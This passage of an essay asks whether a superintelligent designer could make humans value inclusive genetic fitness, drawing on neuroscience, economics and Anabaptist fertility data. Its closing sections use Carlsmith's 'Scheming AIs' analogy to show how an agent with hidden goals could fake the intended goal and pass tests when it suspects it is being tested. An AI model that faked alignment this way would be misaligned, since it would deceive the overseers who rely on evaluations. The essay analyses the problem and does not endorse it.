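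This could also attach fear to the wrong idea. Someone daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears might learn to fear the singer. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and predictors, but calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and presents the May 2026 version of the paper as a sketch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* is sympathetic to the theory, but says it is far from validated in its details. As supporting evidence, the article notes that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the innate complexity. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different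 parts of a learning centre, so a brain can train many separate predictors.

If Byrnes is right, the designer can connect a drive to a concept without knowing where in the brain the concept will form. The designer would still need a teaching signal that tracks fitness. If a baby's cry supplied that signal, the predictor would learn to recognise situations with crying babies, and people would care about those situations instead of fitness.

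### A slot for the concept of fitness

The fourth and last proposal in Peter Barnett's January 2024 post resembles this mechanism. Barnett thinks fitness is too abstract for evolution to build in, so the god in his post tries to breed people who easily learn the concept and have a "slot" for it. Whatever fills the slot becomes a terminal goal. He models this on gender. A baby doesn't know what a man or a woman is, but later learns, and usually becomes attracted to one or the other.

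To create the slot, the god sets up a society in which understanding and pursuing inclusive fitness makes people extremely attractive. He has to threaten the first generations to make them behave this way and teach their children to do the same. Barnett guesses that selection might produce the slot in tens to thousands of generations. But someone who talks about fitness just to attract a spouse does as well as someone who values it, so the god may only breed people who are good at pleasing others.

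The superintelligent designer can build the slot directly instead of breeding for it, but must decide which concepts the slot will accept. Barnett suggests that people already have a slot for their group's beliefs, which accepts almost any religion or ideology. A slot for fitness would have to accept the concept of inclusive fitness and reject similar ones, such as family honour or a large household. Byrnes's predictor could serve as the slot, with its teaching signal determining which concepts it accepts.

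### What a superintelligent designer could add

The rest of the mechanism is conjecture. Nobody has built or tested it, though some of its parts have natural precedents.

The designer could start with cues the senses can detect, then build up to the idea in stages. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that does this for a much simpler idea. Their simulated infant has an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and uses it to learn what a hand looks like. It then uses an innate face detector to learn where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. For fitness, an infant could first learn who its mother is, then recognise her other babies as siblings, and then learn that every person was once some woman's baby.

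Innate knowledge of heredity would help with the next stage. Solomon and colleagues (1996), in *Like Father, Like Son*, told children about a boy who was born to one man and raised by another. Children were about seven before they reliably judged that the boy would look like his birth father but share the beliefs of the man who raised him. The designer could make this distinction innate and give children of about five a strong curiosity about who is whose child. Nearly every child would then work out the same family relationships at about the same age, so the concept of descent would form more predictably.

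The designer would then need to train a detector for fitness itself. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* suggested how genes might locate a brain's concept of a tree. The genome could encode a few compressed pictures of trees, and once the brain had developed, a search could find the neuron that responded most strongly to them. Turner thought such schemes usually fail in practice. They could fail more easily for fitness, because it has no typical appearance.

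Examples of fitness would have to be situations, and the brain might generate them itself. A modest precedent is the waves of spontaneous activity that cross a young mammal's retinas before its eyes open and help to organise its visual system. The designer's children could dream about imaginary families whose members are born, marry, adopt and die. A small innate circuit would generate each family tree, calculate how the dreamer's inclusive fitness changed, and use the answer as the teaching signal. The calculation is easy, since relatedness halves at each step between parent and child. Turning the tree into a dream that the child's brain would interpret correctly is much harder, so the earlier stages have to connect the innate circuits to ideas such as "mother" and "baby".

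The dreams should include cases in which similar concepts lead to different answers. The table shows three such cases, using the designer's specification, which counts a woman's own child as 1.

| Event in the dream | Babies in her care | People she considers family | Her inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adopts a stranger's baby | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A stranger bears a child from her donated egg | 0 | 0 | +1 |
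| Her help saves her brother's newborn, who grows up | 0 | +1 | +½ |

In principle, about 20 yes-or-no examples could single out one of a million candidate concepts in a brain, if each example ruled out half of those that remained (2^20 is 1,048,576). Real examples would rule out fewer, because many concepts agree about nearly every case. If two concepts differed only in one situation, such as uploading a child's mind, dreams that left out that situation couldn't separate them, so the designer would have to include every situation it cared about.

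The designer also has to decide when the detector stops learning. A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out that a person's learned concepts keep changing, so a detector that stops learning will gradually lose accuracy. Suppose it stops when a girl is 15 and thinks of relatives as people who share her blood. If she later studies genetics and reorganises her ideas, the detector may still respond to her old idea of a relative. If the dreams continue all her life, the detector can adjust to her new ideas, but the innate circuit must then turn the same family trees into dreams that make sense to a geneticist.

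### Does the genome have enough room?

In an exchange with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky estimated that about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome specify the brain's wiring. At 2 bits per letter, the whole genome is 750 megabytes. He supposed that 90% of this is junk, leaving 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain.

Both percentages are round guesses, and one reader asked how much of his reasoning would change if the answer were 75 megabytes or 750 kilobytes. The first guess is reasonable, since comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves roughly 8% of the human genome, although the ENCODE project reported in 2012 that 80% of it shows some biochemical activity. The second is harder to defend, because many genes help build both the brain and other organs. If 8% of the genome matters and half of that affects the brain, the total is 30 megabytes.

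If each of an adult brain's hundred trillion connections stored one byte, the brain would hold about 13 million times Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. A comment on *The heritability of human values* makes a similar comparison for motives, with a guess that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The designer therefore can't list what its people should want in every situation and has to rely on their learning.

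But the designer could use more than 7.5 megabytes, which is an estimate of how much evolution used. It could write in the parts of the genome that do nothing, or even make the genome longer. The Australian lungfish's genome has about 43 billion letters, some 14 times as many as the human genome.

A definition of inclusive fitness runs to about 250 characters in English, so the 7.5 megabytes available could hold it 30,000 times. The innate circuit that scores the family trees might also be small. The designer would need far more space for the machinery that turns those trees into something a child's brain can understand, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

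## One explicit fitness goal or many separate drives?

If a genome can attach motivation to the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, the designer still has to decide what else people should want. It could remove every other motive, so that people ate, married and fed their babies only because they had worked out that this would raise their fitness. Or it could keep hunger, lust and parental love, and add fitness as a further goal. The choice matters even to a designer who cares only about what people value, because a child who valued nothing but fitness could starve before it was old enough to work out that eating raises fitness.

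### The pure fitness reasoner

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky calls someone whose only motive is inclusive genetic fitness a "pure reproductive consequentialist". Such people would eat because they believed food was necessary for reproduction, and would give up sweets if sweets began to reduce their fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they became so ill that they used more than they contributed, and would then kill themselves.

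A pure fitness reasoner's life could look more ordinary than Yudkowsky's sketch suggests. She might use contraception to space her births, because having fewer, better-fed children can lead to more grandchildren. She might also have sex while pregnant if it kept a useful husband at home.

People sometimes object that an organism with no drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky answers that it will eat if it wants to reproduce and knows that starving would prevent this. He makes the same argument about curiosity. A person who investigated only when she saw a specific reason would miss many useful discoveries, but if she knew this, she would have a reason to explore more widely.

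Under both answers, the person must know a great deal. Yudkowsky concedes that an agent that tried to maximise inclusive fitness without detailed knowledge "would fall flat on its face". Biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last century, including why animals help others who will return the favour. Yudkowsky's reproductive consequentialist therefore needs inborn knowledge of such facts as well as the goal. He thinks that selection never produced such an agent because it could not rebuild a reward-driven brain all at once, though it might produce one in another billion years.

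Young children couldn't use a library because they can't yet reason. A newborn has to suck within its first days, and a toddler has to stay near its parents long before it can understand how this affects its chances of having descendants. So even this design needs reflexes and some childhood drives, which could fade as the child learns to plan.

In a comment titled *Why not become a pure reproductive consequentialist?*, a reader of the essay listed what such an adult would do today. He would donate sperm, avoid sugary food, and ignore his desire for sex unless he wanted a child or the desire became too distracting. Once he could no longer have children, he would devote himself to other people, relatives first. The reader did not plan to live this way but was astonished by how closely the list matched what people already do.

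### The domain-specificity objection

Evolutionary psychologists have argued that selection could not produce a mind that pursues fitness as such. The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in 1992 that no mechanism can strive for fitness in general, because there is no general method of achieving it. In papers from 1990 and 1992, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that people execute specific adaptations rather than try to maximise fitness.

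One of their reasons is that the same behaviour can help in one domain and do harm in another. A man usually raises his inclusive fitness by helping his sister and lowers it by having children with her. Another reason is that the effects of a choice on fitness often appear too late for anyone to learn from them. A woman who had children with her brother would need years to find out that they were less healthy than other children, and two or three cases would be too few to rule out bad luck. There are also too many possibilities to consider. Someone who could do any of ten things each hour would have 10^16 possible plans for a sixteen-hour day.

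The differences between domains are a serious problem for a mind that applies one simple rule everywhere, such as "be close to relatives", but much less of a problem for someone with one goal and plenty of knowledge. A shopkeeper who wants only profit haggles with suppliers and flatters customers without needing a separate desire for each.

The designer can also solve most of the learning problem by supplying the knowledge at birth. If the woman is born knowing that the children of siblings are often unhealthy, she doesn't have to find out. But the knowledge could take up a lot of space. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, remark that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands. Two thousand pages of 3,000 characters each come to 6 megabytes,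 which is most of the 7.5 megabytes that Yudkowsky estimated for the brain's wiring. The designer can, however, make the genome longer.

People have limited time to think, however much they know. A man with a fish bone in his windpipe has to cough before he can consider his grandchildren, and nobody can search 10^16 plans in a few hours. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, lists this limit among the reasons why nature might give people simpler aims than its own. Even a superintelligent designer would face this problem, because the people it designed would be only as intelligent as we are.

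*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares human desires for things like food to the scores a chess program gives positions. Both help with a goal too distant to calculate. IBM's Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored each position it reached by the pieces left and how well they were placed. The comparison also suggests a way to keep a single goal. A chess program gives up its queen when it calculates that this forces checkmate, because the queen's value is only an estimate of how much the piece helps the program win.

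### Why would selection make people enjoy food?

Economists have asked why people want anything besides descendants, if descendants are all that counts in evolution. Robson treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal has to leave decisions to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a shop owner might give her manager a share of the profits because he knows things about the shop that she doesn't. In Robson's version, natural selection is the principal, the individual is the agent, and the individual's desires take the place of the contract. Collins dislikes the metaphor in *The evolution of happiness*, but it fits the thought experiment well because the superintelligent designer really is a principal.

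A genome needs less information to encode desires than to encode an instruction for every choice. With 100 foods, it would need 4,950 instructions to cover every pair, but only 100 values if the animal picks whichever food it values more. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson shows that individuals with suitable desires can also adapt quickly when they face gambles whose odds they don't know.

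This explains why people have desires, but not why they desire anything other than offspring. Robson's answer is that nobody has enough children to learn from experience which choices lead to more of them. A woman who tried two diets and compared the number of babies she had on each would often draw the wrong conclusion by chance. An inherited taste for the better diet reflects the experience of thousands of ancestors.

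Samuelson and Swinkels worked out exactly when a direct desire helps. In their model, a person makes a single choice, such as whether to take a meal or pass it up. If she takes it, she succeeds with probability p, where success means surviving to reproduce. If she passes it up, she succeeds with probability q. She has only rough signs of p and q, from which she estimates the difference between them. Success is worth 1 to her and the meal itself is worth y, so she eats when

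y + (her estimate of p − q) > 0

If y is 0, she cares only about success. Selection can adjust y but, by assumption, can't give her knowledge of which signs are more reliable, so she has to interpret them all by the same rule.

Caring only about success is best for a person exactly when eating and the alternative are, on average, equally likely to bring success in the cases where she judges them equally likely. This condition holds for anyone who interprets the signs correctly, and enjoying eating for its own sake could then only make her choices worse. But if eating is on average the better choice in the cases she judges equal, she will succeed more often if she also enjoys eating for its own sake.

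Suppose the true average advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half of her estimate. When she thinks eating makes no difference, it raises her chance of success by 10 percentage points. She should eat whenever her estimate is above −0.2, so the best value of y is 0.2. If her estimates were much less informative, with a true advantage of 0.1 plus only a twentieth of her estimate, the best value would be 2. She would then always eat, because no estimate can fall below −1. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds.

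In another of their examples, she knows p exactly, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of success if she doesn't eat, q, is always one third, but she has no idea of this, and her impression of q is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she cares only about success, she succeeds 50% of the time. With the best possible taste for eating, for which y is one third, she succeeds 52.5% of the time. If she cares only about success and knows q, she succeeds 55.6% of the time. The drive recovers less than half of the success she loses through ignorance, so a designer that could tell her q would do better to do that and leave the drive out.

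Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that if selection could give people the right beliefs, it would only need to make them value reproductive success. Their case for direct desires therefore depends on selection's inability to give people those beliefs, a limit the superintelligent designer may not have.

Rayo and Robson (2012) reach a similar result in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. If people know everything their ancestors' experience has shown, it is best for them to desire only offspring. If they don't, a suitable extra desire can lead them to the same choices that full knowledge would.

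For example, suppose a woman is deciding how much weight to gain before winter. Her own look at the season suggests 4 kilos, while her ancestors' experience suggests 10 and is four times as precise. The best choice weighs the two figures by their precision:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 kilos

One woman could arrive at 8.8 kilos by knowing her ancestors' figure and taking the average herself. Another could arrive at it without knowing the figure, if she wanted to be 10 kilos heavier for its own sake. In Rayo and Robson's formula, this desire has a weight of 4 and fitness has a weight of 1. The two women behave identically until one autumn they both move into a heated house with a full larder. The first knows the figure came from cold winters, so she ignores it and gains 4 kilos. The second still wants to be 10 kilos heavier, so she gains 8.8.

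The formula also shows which drives are worth having. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger overall. People rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so an inherited fear serves them well. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and their own judgment of a particular crossing is better than any inherited rule.

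Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model happiness as a tool for ranking actions. They find that selection favours happiness that depends on how success compares with a benchmark, which moves as circumstances change. A moving benchmark could help a person whose pleasure can't keep growing with the number of her descendants. If her benchmark had risen to a thousand descendants, the next one could please her as much as the first did. She would also soon get used to having one more, so her happiness could help her choose between two plans but would be a poor guide to how many descendants she had.

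### How much change makes the explicit goal better?

A drive is a fixed response to past conditions, while someone with an explicit goal can respond to current ones. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare the value of the two with an example in which a person must choose between two ways of life. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, for an average of 5/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise, for an average of 4/3.

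Someone who wants offspring but knows nothing about the options can try each of them once and keep the better one, tossing a coin if they do equally well. She chooses A with probability

(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (4/9) = 2/3

because A beats B in 4/9 of cases and they tie in another 4/9. Her average is 14/9, or about 1.556 offspring. If she had inherited a preference for A, she would always choose correctly and average 1.667. Her ancestors' experience is far more reliable than hers, since even 100 trials of each option would point to the wrong one less than once in a million times.

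In Robson and Robalino's example, A is always better. Suppose instead there is a chance c that the environment has changed since the ancestors' time and the two options have swapped. The person with an innate preference for A now averages 5/3 − c/3, while the person who tries both still averages 14/9. These are equal when c is 1/3. If c is higher, wanting offspring without knowing which option is better does better on average than the inherited preference.

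The designer can do better than either by giving a person both the explicit goal and her ancestors' knowledge, as a belief that A was better and probably still is. She also tries each option once. B is four times as likely to do better in her trial if the options have swapped as it is if they haven't. If B does do better, she should therefore switch to it when 4c is greater than 1 − c, which means when c, the chance of a swap, is above 20%.

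| Chance that the options have swapped | Innate preference for A | Explicit goal, no inherited knowledge | Explicit goal with inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.667 | 1.556 | 1.667 |
| 10% | 1.633 | 1.556 | 1.633 |
| 20% | 1.600 | 1.556 | 1.600 |
| 30% | 1.567 | 1.556 | 1.585 |
| 40% | 1.533 | 1.556 | 1.570 |
| 50% | 1.500 | 1.556 | 1.556 |

The person with both the goal and the knowledge never does worse than the others. If she gains more experience by trying each option three times, she starts to do better than someone with the innate preference once the chance of a swap is above about 1.5%, although the gain is tiny at first. Without inherited knowledge, she would do better only if the chance were above 21%.

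These figures don't include any offspring she would lose by thinking. If weighing the evidence reduced her offspring by 2%, through lost time or missed opportunities, the break-even point with one trial of each option would rise from 20% to about 37%. In *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant wondered whether people with the right instincts would outcompete those who spent too long thinking, and whether that would require a fixed environment. Another doubted that instincts could beat a sufficiently smart reasoner in a complicated environment. They could both be right, since the answer depends on how often the environment changes and how much thinking reduces the number of offspring.

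The chance of a change also differs greatly between drives. Fire will still burn people's hands in a thousand years, so an innate urge to pull away from it has almost no downside. For the sex drive, the chance of a change is close to 100%, because people as clever as we are will invent contraception. An innate preference for A would then produce about 1.33 offspring, the worst possible result in this example. Real losses can be much larger, as the hundred couples with contraceptive implants showed.

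### Which motive makes a reliable parent?

Children need years of care, and if a parent gives up halfway, the care already given may be wasted. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked which motive natural selection would have produced to make parents provide this care. Parents might want their children to do well for its own sake. They might instead want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel bad whenever their children did badly. Or they might have both motives.

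Sober and Wilson compared these designs on whether they were available to selection, how much energy they used and how reliably they produced care. They saw no important difference on the first two, but thought direct concern for the child was more reliable. A parent who seeks only pleasure has to feel distress every time the child is in trouble, and that connection will sometimes fail. Seeing the child do well also has to please her more than chocolate ice cream or a head massage.

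In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) finds neither point convincing. Fear, anger and disgust also depend on a connection between a belief and a feeling. Selection could have replaced fear with a direct desire to take protective action, but evidently didn't. An imperfect connection can therefore be good enough. Stich adds that a parent might help her child so that she herself won't feel bad later, which doesn't require her to feel distress now.

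Stich takes another of Sober and Wilson's arguments more seriously. The pleasure-seeking parent looks after her child only because she believes this will make her feel better, and experience can change that belief. After a month of interrupted sleep, she might reasonably conclude that children are a poor source of pleasure. Stich replies that the brain may hold some beliefs in a form that ordinary evidence can't easily change. *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, a later reassessment of the debate, reports that he finds three of their four arguments unconvincing and thinks an egoist could reply to the fourth in several ways.

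Neither side had the fitness reasoner in mind, but she resembles the pleasure-seeker in that her child's welfare is only a means to her goal. Her care is more reliable than the pleasure-seeker's, because sleepless nights are no evidence that the child won't have descendants. But if fitness is her only goal, false evidence about kinship, such as a forged DNA test, could quickly end her care, whereas a mother who loves the child would keep caring for it.

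The designer could use Stich's reply and make the belief "raising this child increases my fitness" impossible to change. But a mother would then keep acting on it even when it was false, for example if a hospital had given her the wrong baby. A belief that no evidence can change has the same effect on her behaviour as a drive, because it is reliable while conditions stay the same but doesn't help her notice when they change.

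Love can have a further advantage, because other people can recognise it. The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1988 that emotions work as commitments. A man who calculates everything by fitness may leave his wife when she can have no more children, so a woman who can foresee this will prefer someone who loves her. He would understand the problem and promise to stay, but she would have little reason to believe him. He would do better if he were unable to leave, so a designer concerned with fitness might make him capable of love that he can't switch off. This would help only if others could tell real love from a good imitation.

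### A mixed design

The arguments favour a person who has an explicit fitness goal, a large stock of inherited knowledge and most of the ordinary human feelings. Reflexes would handle whatever can't wait, and childhood drives would keep her alive until she could plan. Hunger, fear and affection would still direct her attention in adulthood, since she can't calculate the effect of every action on her descendants. These feelings should be strongest where her judgement is poor and conditions rarely change, as with choking or large carnivores. The designer should weaken the desires for sex and sweet food, because people are very good at inventing substitutes for both.

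A person whose explicit goal was inclusive genetic fitness would probably have done about as well among foragers as people with ordinary drives. She would have made many of the same choices for much the same inherited reasons, and lost a little fitness to the time she spent thinking. In a modern city she would do far better than they do. She would know that a contraceptive implant lowers her fitness, and a brother with the same goal would donate to a sperm bank.

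Whether a person values fitness for its own sake depends on how her feelings affect her decisions. The woman who wanted to be 10 kilos heavier also cared about fitness, but she gave her weight four times as much importance and would have accepted fewer expected children to gain the 10 kilos. She fails the designer's requirement that fitness come first in a conflict. A person whose hunger works like a chess program's score for the queen can meet that requirement. She usually eats when she feels hungry, but once she is convinced that another meal would leave her with fewer descendants, the hunger no longer gives her a reason to eat. It may still be unpleasant, and she may have to lock the cupboard to stop herself from eating.

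Reflexes aren't evidence against her valuing fitness, since being unable to stop coughing only limits what she can do. Love that she can't switch off is a harder case. If she keeps feeding a child at the expense of her own children after learning that it is a stranger's, then on that occasion she puts the child before her fitness. The designer could accept a few such exceptions because this kind of love brings her a better husband and more children overall, but they would still be exceptions to the goal it set out to build.

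Someone can also sincerely value fitness but rank it too low. One person who replied to the list of what a reproductive consequentialist would do had decided to follow it, except for anything that wasn't fun. He planned to have many children but ruled out sperm banks. He may well leave more descendants than most people, but he puts enjoyment above fitness, so the designer would not have succeeded.

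## Upbringing, culture and testing whether the goal is held for its own sake

The designer could use culture as well as genes to instill the goal. People learn goals from those who raise them, and some make large sacrifices for what they learned. Catholic priests, for example, give up having children. If a culture can persuade healthy adults to do that, perhaps another could persuade them to want as many descendants as possible. The designer has to consider culture in any case, because people will probably need someone to teach them genetics before they can value inclusive genetic fitness.

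### A society that honours fitness

In Barnett's second proposal, the god sets up a society where every child learns genetics. Adults also teach children, perhaps as a religious duty, that inclusive fitness is the most important thing in life. Children learn to calculate what fraction of their genes they share with each relative, and adults train them to care about relatives in that proportion.

The god can do this without knowing how to rewire a brain, because he can use motives people already have. They want approval and fear punishment, and many take religion seriously. One participant in the wider debate thought he could easily write a novel about a world that had long honoured people who maximised their genetic fitness. Another replied that being able to write the story doesn't show that such a world is plausible.

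Aristocracies are a partial precedent. According to one commenter, furthering the bloodline was arguably the main goal of most nobles throughout history. But many noble families cared at least as much about the family name. Roman aristocrats without sons often adopted a grown man to continue the family, and the emperor Nerva adopted Trajan, who was not related to him.

Barnett expects the culture to drift, as religions do, once the god leaves it alone. Individuals can drift too. A woman might think hard about ethics and find no reason to care about inclusive fitness. Or she might reason from the genetics she learned at school that all living things have DNA and a common ancestor, and devote herself to increasing the total number of living things instead of the goal her teachers intended.

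The other problem is conformity. A culture that teaches through approval can only influence people who want approval, and some of them will pursue fitness just to get it. They will have large families and say they value their genes for as long as their neighbours do. Others may come to value fitness for its own sake, but the god can't easily tell who they are. Barnett adds that true believers have no reliable way to pass their belief on to their children. If each parent succeeded with 85% of their children, the chance of the belief being passed down through ten generations along any one line of descent would be 0.85^10, or about 20%.

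### What the Amish and the Hutterites show

No known society teaches its children to maximise inclusive fitness, but some religious communities have had large families for generations while the people around them had small ones. The Amish and the Hutterites, for example, come from the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe and now live mostly in rural North America. The Amish live in family households, while the Hutterites live in colonies whose members share property.

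Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimated Amish fertility from a national survey and from 71 directories in which Amish communities list their own families. In the survey, they identified probable Amish households mainly by their use of Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect. Both sources gave just over six children per woman, while the national figure fell from slightly over 2 in 2007 to about 1.66.

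| | Amish | Hutterites |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier births per woman | About 6 (women born in the 1950s) | More than 10 (until the mid-twentieth century) |
| Later births per woman | Just over 6 (2000–2021) | 4.8 (1990) |
| Share of children who stay | 85% or more | 98% into the 1970s, lower now |
| Population | 421,200 (2026) | 58,392 (2024) |

The Amish figures suggest that a culture can keep families large for a long time without special genes or any teaching about genetics. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) reports that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, almost entirely through births. Cory Anderson, one of Stone's co-authors, told Penn State that he had found only 154 outsiders who joined in the past 70 or 80 years. He also said nobody has yet explained rigorously why Amish families stayed large when most American families shrank.

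The Hutterites once had even larger families. *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990) gives a median of 10.4 live births for Hutterite women. By 1990 the average was 4.8, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Hutterite fertility fell by more than half in a few decades, although the colonies survived and most of their children still stayed. A culture can therefore lose its large families while keeping its members and its religion.

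Researchers disagree about how much later marriage contributed to the fall in Hutterite fertility. *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing, 1980) estimated that the average age at which Hutterite women in Alberta married rose from 22.0 to 24.9 between 1950 and 1971. The share of women over 30 who had never married rose from 5.4% to 14.8%. But *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* (Sato et al., 1994) followed individual women through a church book and concluded that later marriage could not explain the sharp fall, which began with women born in 1931–35. Those women had fewer births after the age of 30. We would expect this if couples stopped once they had as many children as they wanted, though the paper left the cause open.

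*Modelling the age pattern of fertility* says that Hutterites oppose birth control and that they avoided it unusually strictly until at least the second half of the twentieth century. Their families of ten may therefore have resulted mostly from obeying a rule about contraception. If so, their culture worked like the innate aversion to contraception that the designer could give people, and it produced large families only while people followed the rule.

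There are signs of a similar change among the less strict Amish. Stone and colleagues calculated how many children a woman would have if she were married throughout her fertile years. For Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without telephones, who are probably the most traditional, the figure was 11.2, with no sign of limiting births. For the women in the directories it was 7.1, with modest signs of limiting births. *Changes in Completed Family Size and Reproductive Span in Anabaptist Populations* (Stevenson, Everson and Crawford, 1989) found that families had become significantly smaller since 1870 in each of three Kansas and Nebraska communities of Mennonites, another Anabaptist group.

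None of these communities treats relatives as people who valued inclusive fitness would. Many high-fertility religious groups, including the Amish, to some degree shun members who leave, although practice varies widely between Amish churches. A woman who valued inclusive fitness would help a brother who had left as readily as one who had stayed, because his children would carry the same share of her gene variants. She would also count her own children who left. If an Amish woman has 6.1 children and 85% stay, the church keeps about 5.2, but all 6.1 contribute to her fitness.

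### Three women with eight children

Even if a community honoured fitness, its birth rate wouldn't show what its members valued. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good motives during training, Carlsmith (2023) describes three kinds of people who could come to dominate if natural selection acted on humans for a very long time at today's level of technology. The first values something like inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake. The second values something closely correlated with it, such as having as many children as possible. The third has other long-term goals and pursues fitness to gain the power to achieve them.

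Carlsmith offers this as a loose analogy and has no firm view about which kind would win. But he finds it plausible that groups with an ideology and a long time horizon would eventually dominate, and notes that many of the groups that have come closest to maximising reproduction seem to be of this type.

Suppose Anna values inclusive fitness, Beth wants as many children as possible, and Clara wants her political movement to govern the country in 200 years and expects that to take many descendants. All three have eight children, bring them up well, and praise fitness in public. Anna and Clara may even use the same calculations to decide when to have the next child. Watching them for longer won't help us tell their goals apart unless those goals come to require different choices.

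The table shows what each woman would do in such situations if she were sure that nobody was testing her.

| Situation | Anna (fitness) | Beth (children) | Clara (her movement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves to a society that despises large families | Keeps having children, perhaps discreetly | Keeps having children | Keeps having children if this still helps the movement |
| She can raise ten adopted babies instead of having four of her own | Refuses | Accepts if she would see them as her children | Accepts, and raises all ten in the movement |
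| Strangers will raise fifty children from her donated eggs | Accepts | Has little interest | Has little interest, since the strangers won't teach her beliefs |
| Large numbers no longer give a movement power | Keeps having children | Keeps having children | Loses her reason to have more |
| A perfect fitness optimiser offers to take her place | Accepts | Depends on whether she would see its offspring as her children | Refuses |

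### What each test can show

Barnett suggests the move to a hostile society to find the people who only wanted approval, since they should stop pursuing fitness once others despise them for it. But the move wouldn't expose Beth, who loves having children, and it might not expose Clara, whose movement could value loyalty under persecution. Anna might also say whatever her new neighbours want to hear, because an unpopular goal could leave her without a husband. The tester therefore has to ignore what she says and watch what she does about having children.

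A true believer might also change her mind after years in the new society, as people who leave a cult sometimes do, so her later indifference wouldn't prove that she had been pretending earlier. People who leave the Amish don't provide a clean natural test either, because they chose to leave and, according to Anderson, tend to stay close to Amish communities.

The adoption and donation offers distinguish Anna from Beth better. Ten adopted babies would give Beth a house full of children but add nothing to Anna's inclusive fitness. Fifty donor children would add 50 to Anna's inclusive fitness, but Beth would never hold any of them. A tester needs both offers, because a woman who turned down the adopted babies might dislike crowded houses, and one who donated her eggs might want to help infertile couples.

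Soares proposes a test of whether people value their enjoyments only as a means to fitness. Someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same functions, such as leading people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but uses more far-sighted reasoning. If the person worries that losing their taste in art would put off potential mates, the offer also makes them just enough more attractive to offset this.

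Soares would refuse this offer and expects others to be reluctant too. He asks them to check whether their objections have anything to do with how many descendants they and their relatives will have. Anna should accept the offer even if she loves paintings. If she refuses and can't name any way that accepting would reduce her fitness, she values the paintings for their own sake and ranks them above at least some gain in fitness.

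Soares acknowledges the objection that there may be no small change to human psychology that would greatly increase a person's fitness, since evolution would already have made it. The objection seems less convincing now that sperm banks exist. A man with a slightly stronger wish to donate could father dozens of children, and that wish could not have evolved before there was anywhere to donate.

In the harsher offer, from the start of the debate, a being made of the person's own atoms takes their place and promotes their genes as well as those atoms can. Suppose Anna expects to add 3 to her inclusive fitness if she lives, and the being would add 1,000. She should accept if she thinks the offer has more than a 0.3% chance of being real. But an inborn terror of death could make her refuse anyway, just as a reflex could make her cough, so her refusal would be weaker evidence against her holding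 the goal than it first appears.

Soares says he would eagerly accept a similar exchange if the new being pursued what he would want after ideal reflection. This suggests that having to die isn't the only reason people refuse the original offer. But he would also expect such a being to bring him back soon, while a being devoted to Anna's fitness would bring her back only if that helped her genes.

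### How Clara could pass

All of these tests rely on people acting on their real goals, but Clara may suspect that she is being tested. Suppose the designer lets people who pass raise large families and choose their children's schools, and Clara's movement would gain 100 units from this. Donating eggs for fifty children would take time and cause discomfort, which she counts as a loss of 2 units. If the chance that the offer is a test is p, donating is worth 100p − 2 to her, so she will donate if p is above 2%.

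She can pass most of the other tests just as easily. She turns down the adopted babies and explains that they wouldn't carry her genes. In the hostile society she goes on having children, which she wanted to do anyway. If somebody tells her that having many children no longer brings power, she can have one more in case it's a trick.

The replacement offer is harder for her, because if it's real, the movement loses her and gains nothing. Suppose she counts this as a loss of 500 units. She should then accept only if 100p is greater than 500(1 − p), so she must be at least 83% sure that nobody will carry out the exchange. People will soon be that sure if the designer never carries out such exchanges. Always carrying them out will catch some pretenders, but it will also kill Anna.

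Repeating the tests that are easy to run doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a community of 1,000 has 100 people like Anna, 600 like Beth and 300 like Clara, and that 95% of the people like Anna and Clara pass a test, but only 10% of those like Beth do. Those who pass are 95 people like Anna, 60 like Beth and 285 like Clara, so about 22% of them value fitness. A second test raises the share to almost 25%, but further tests can't raise it above 25%, because there are three people like Clara for every one like Anna and both kinds pass equally often.

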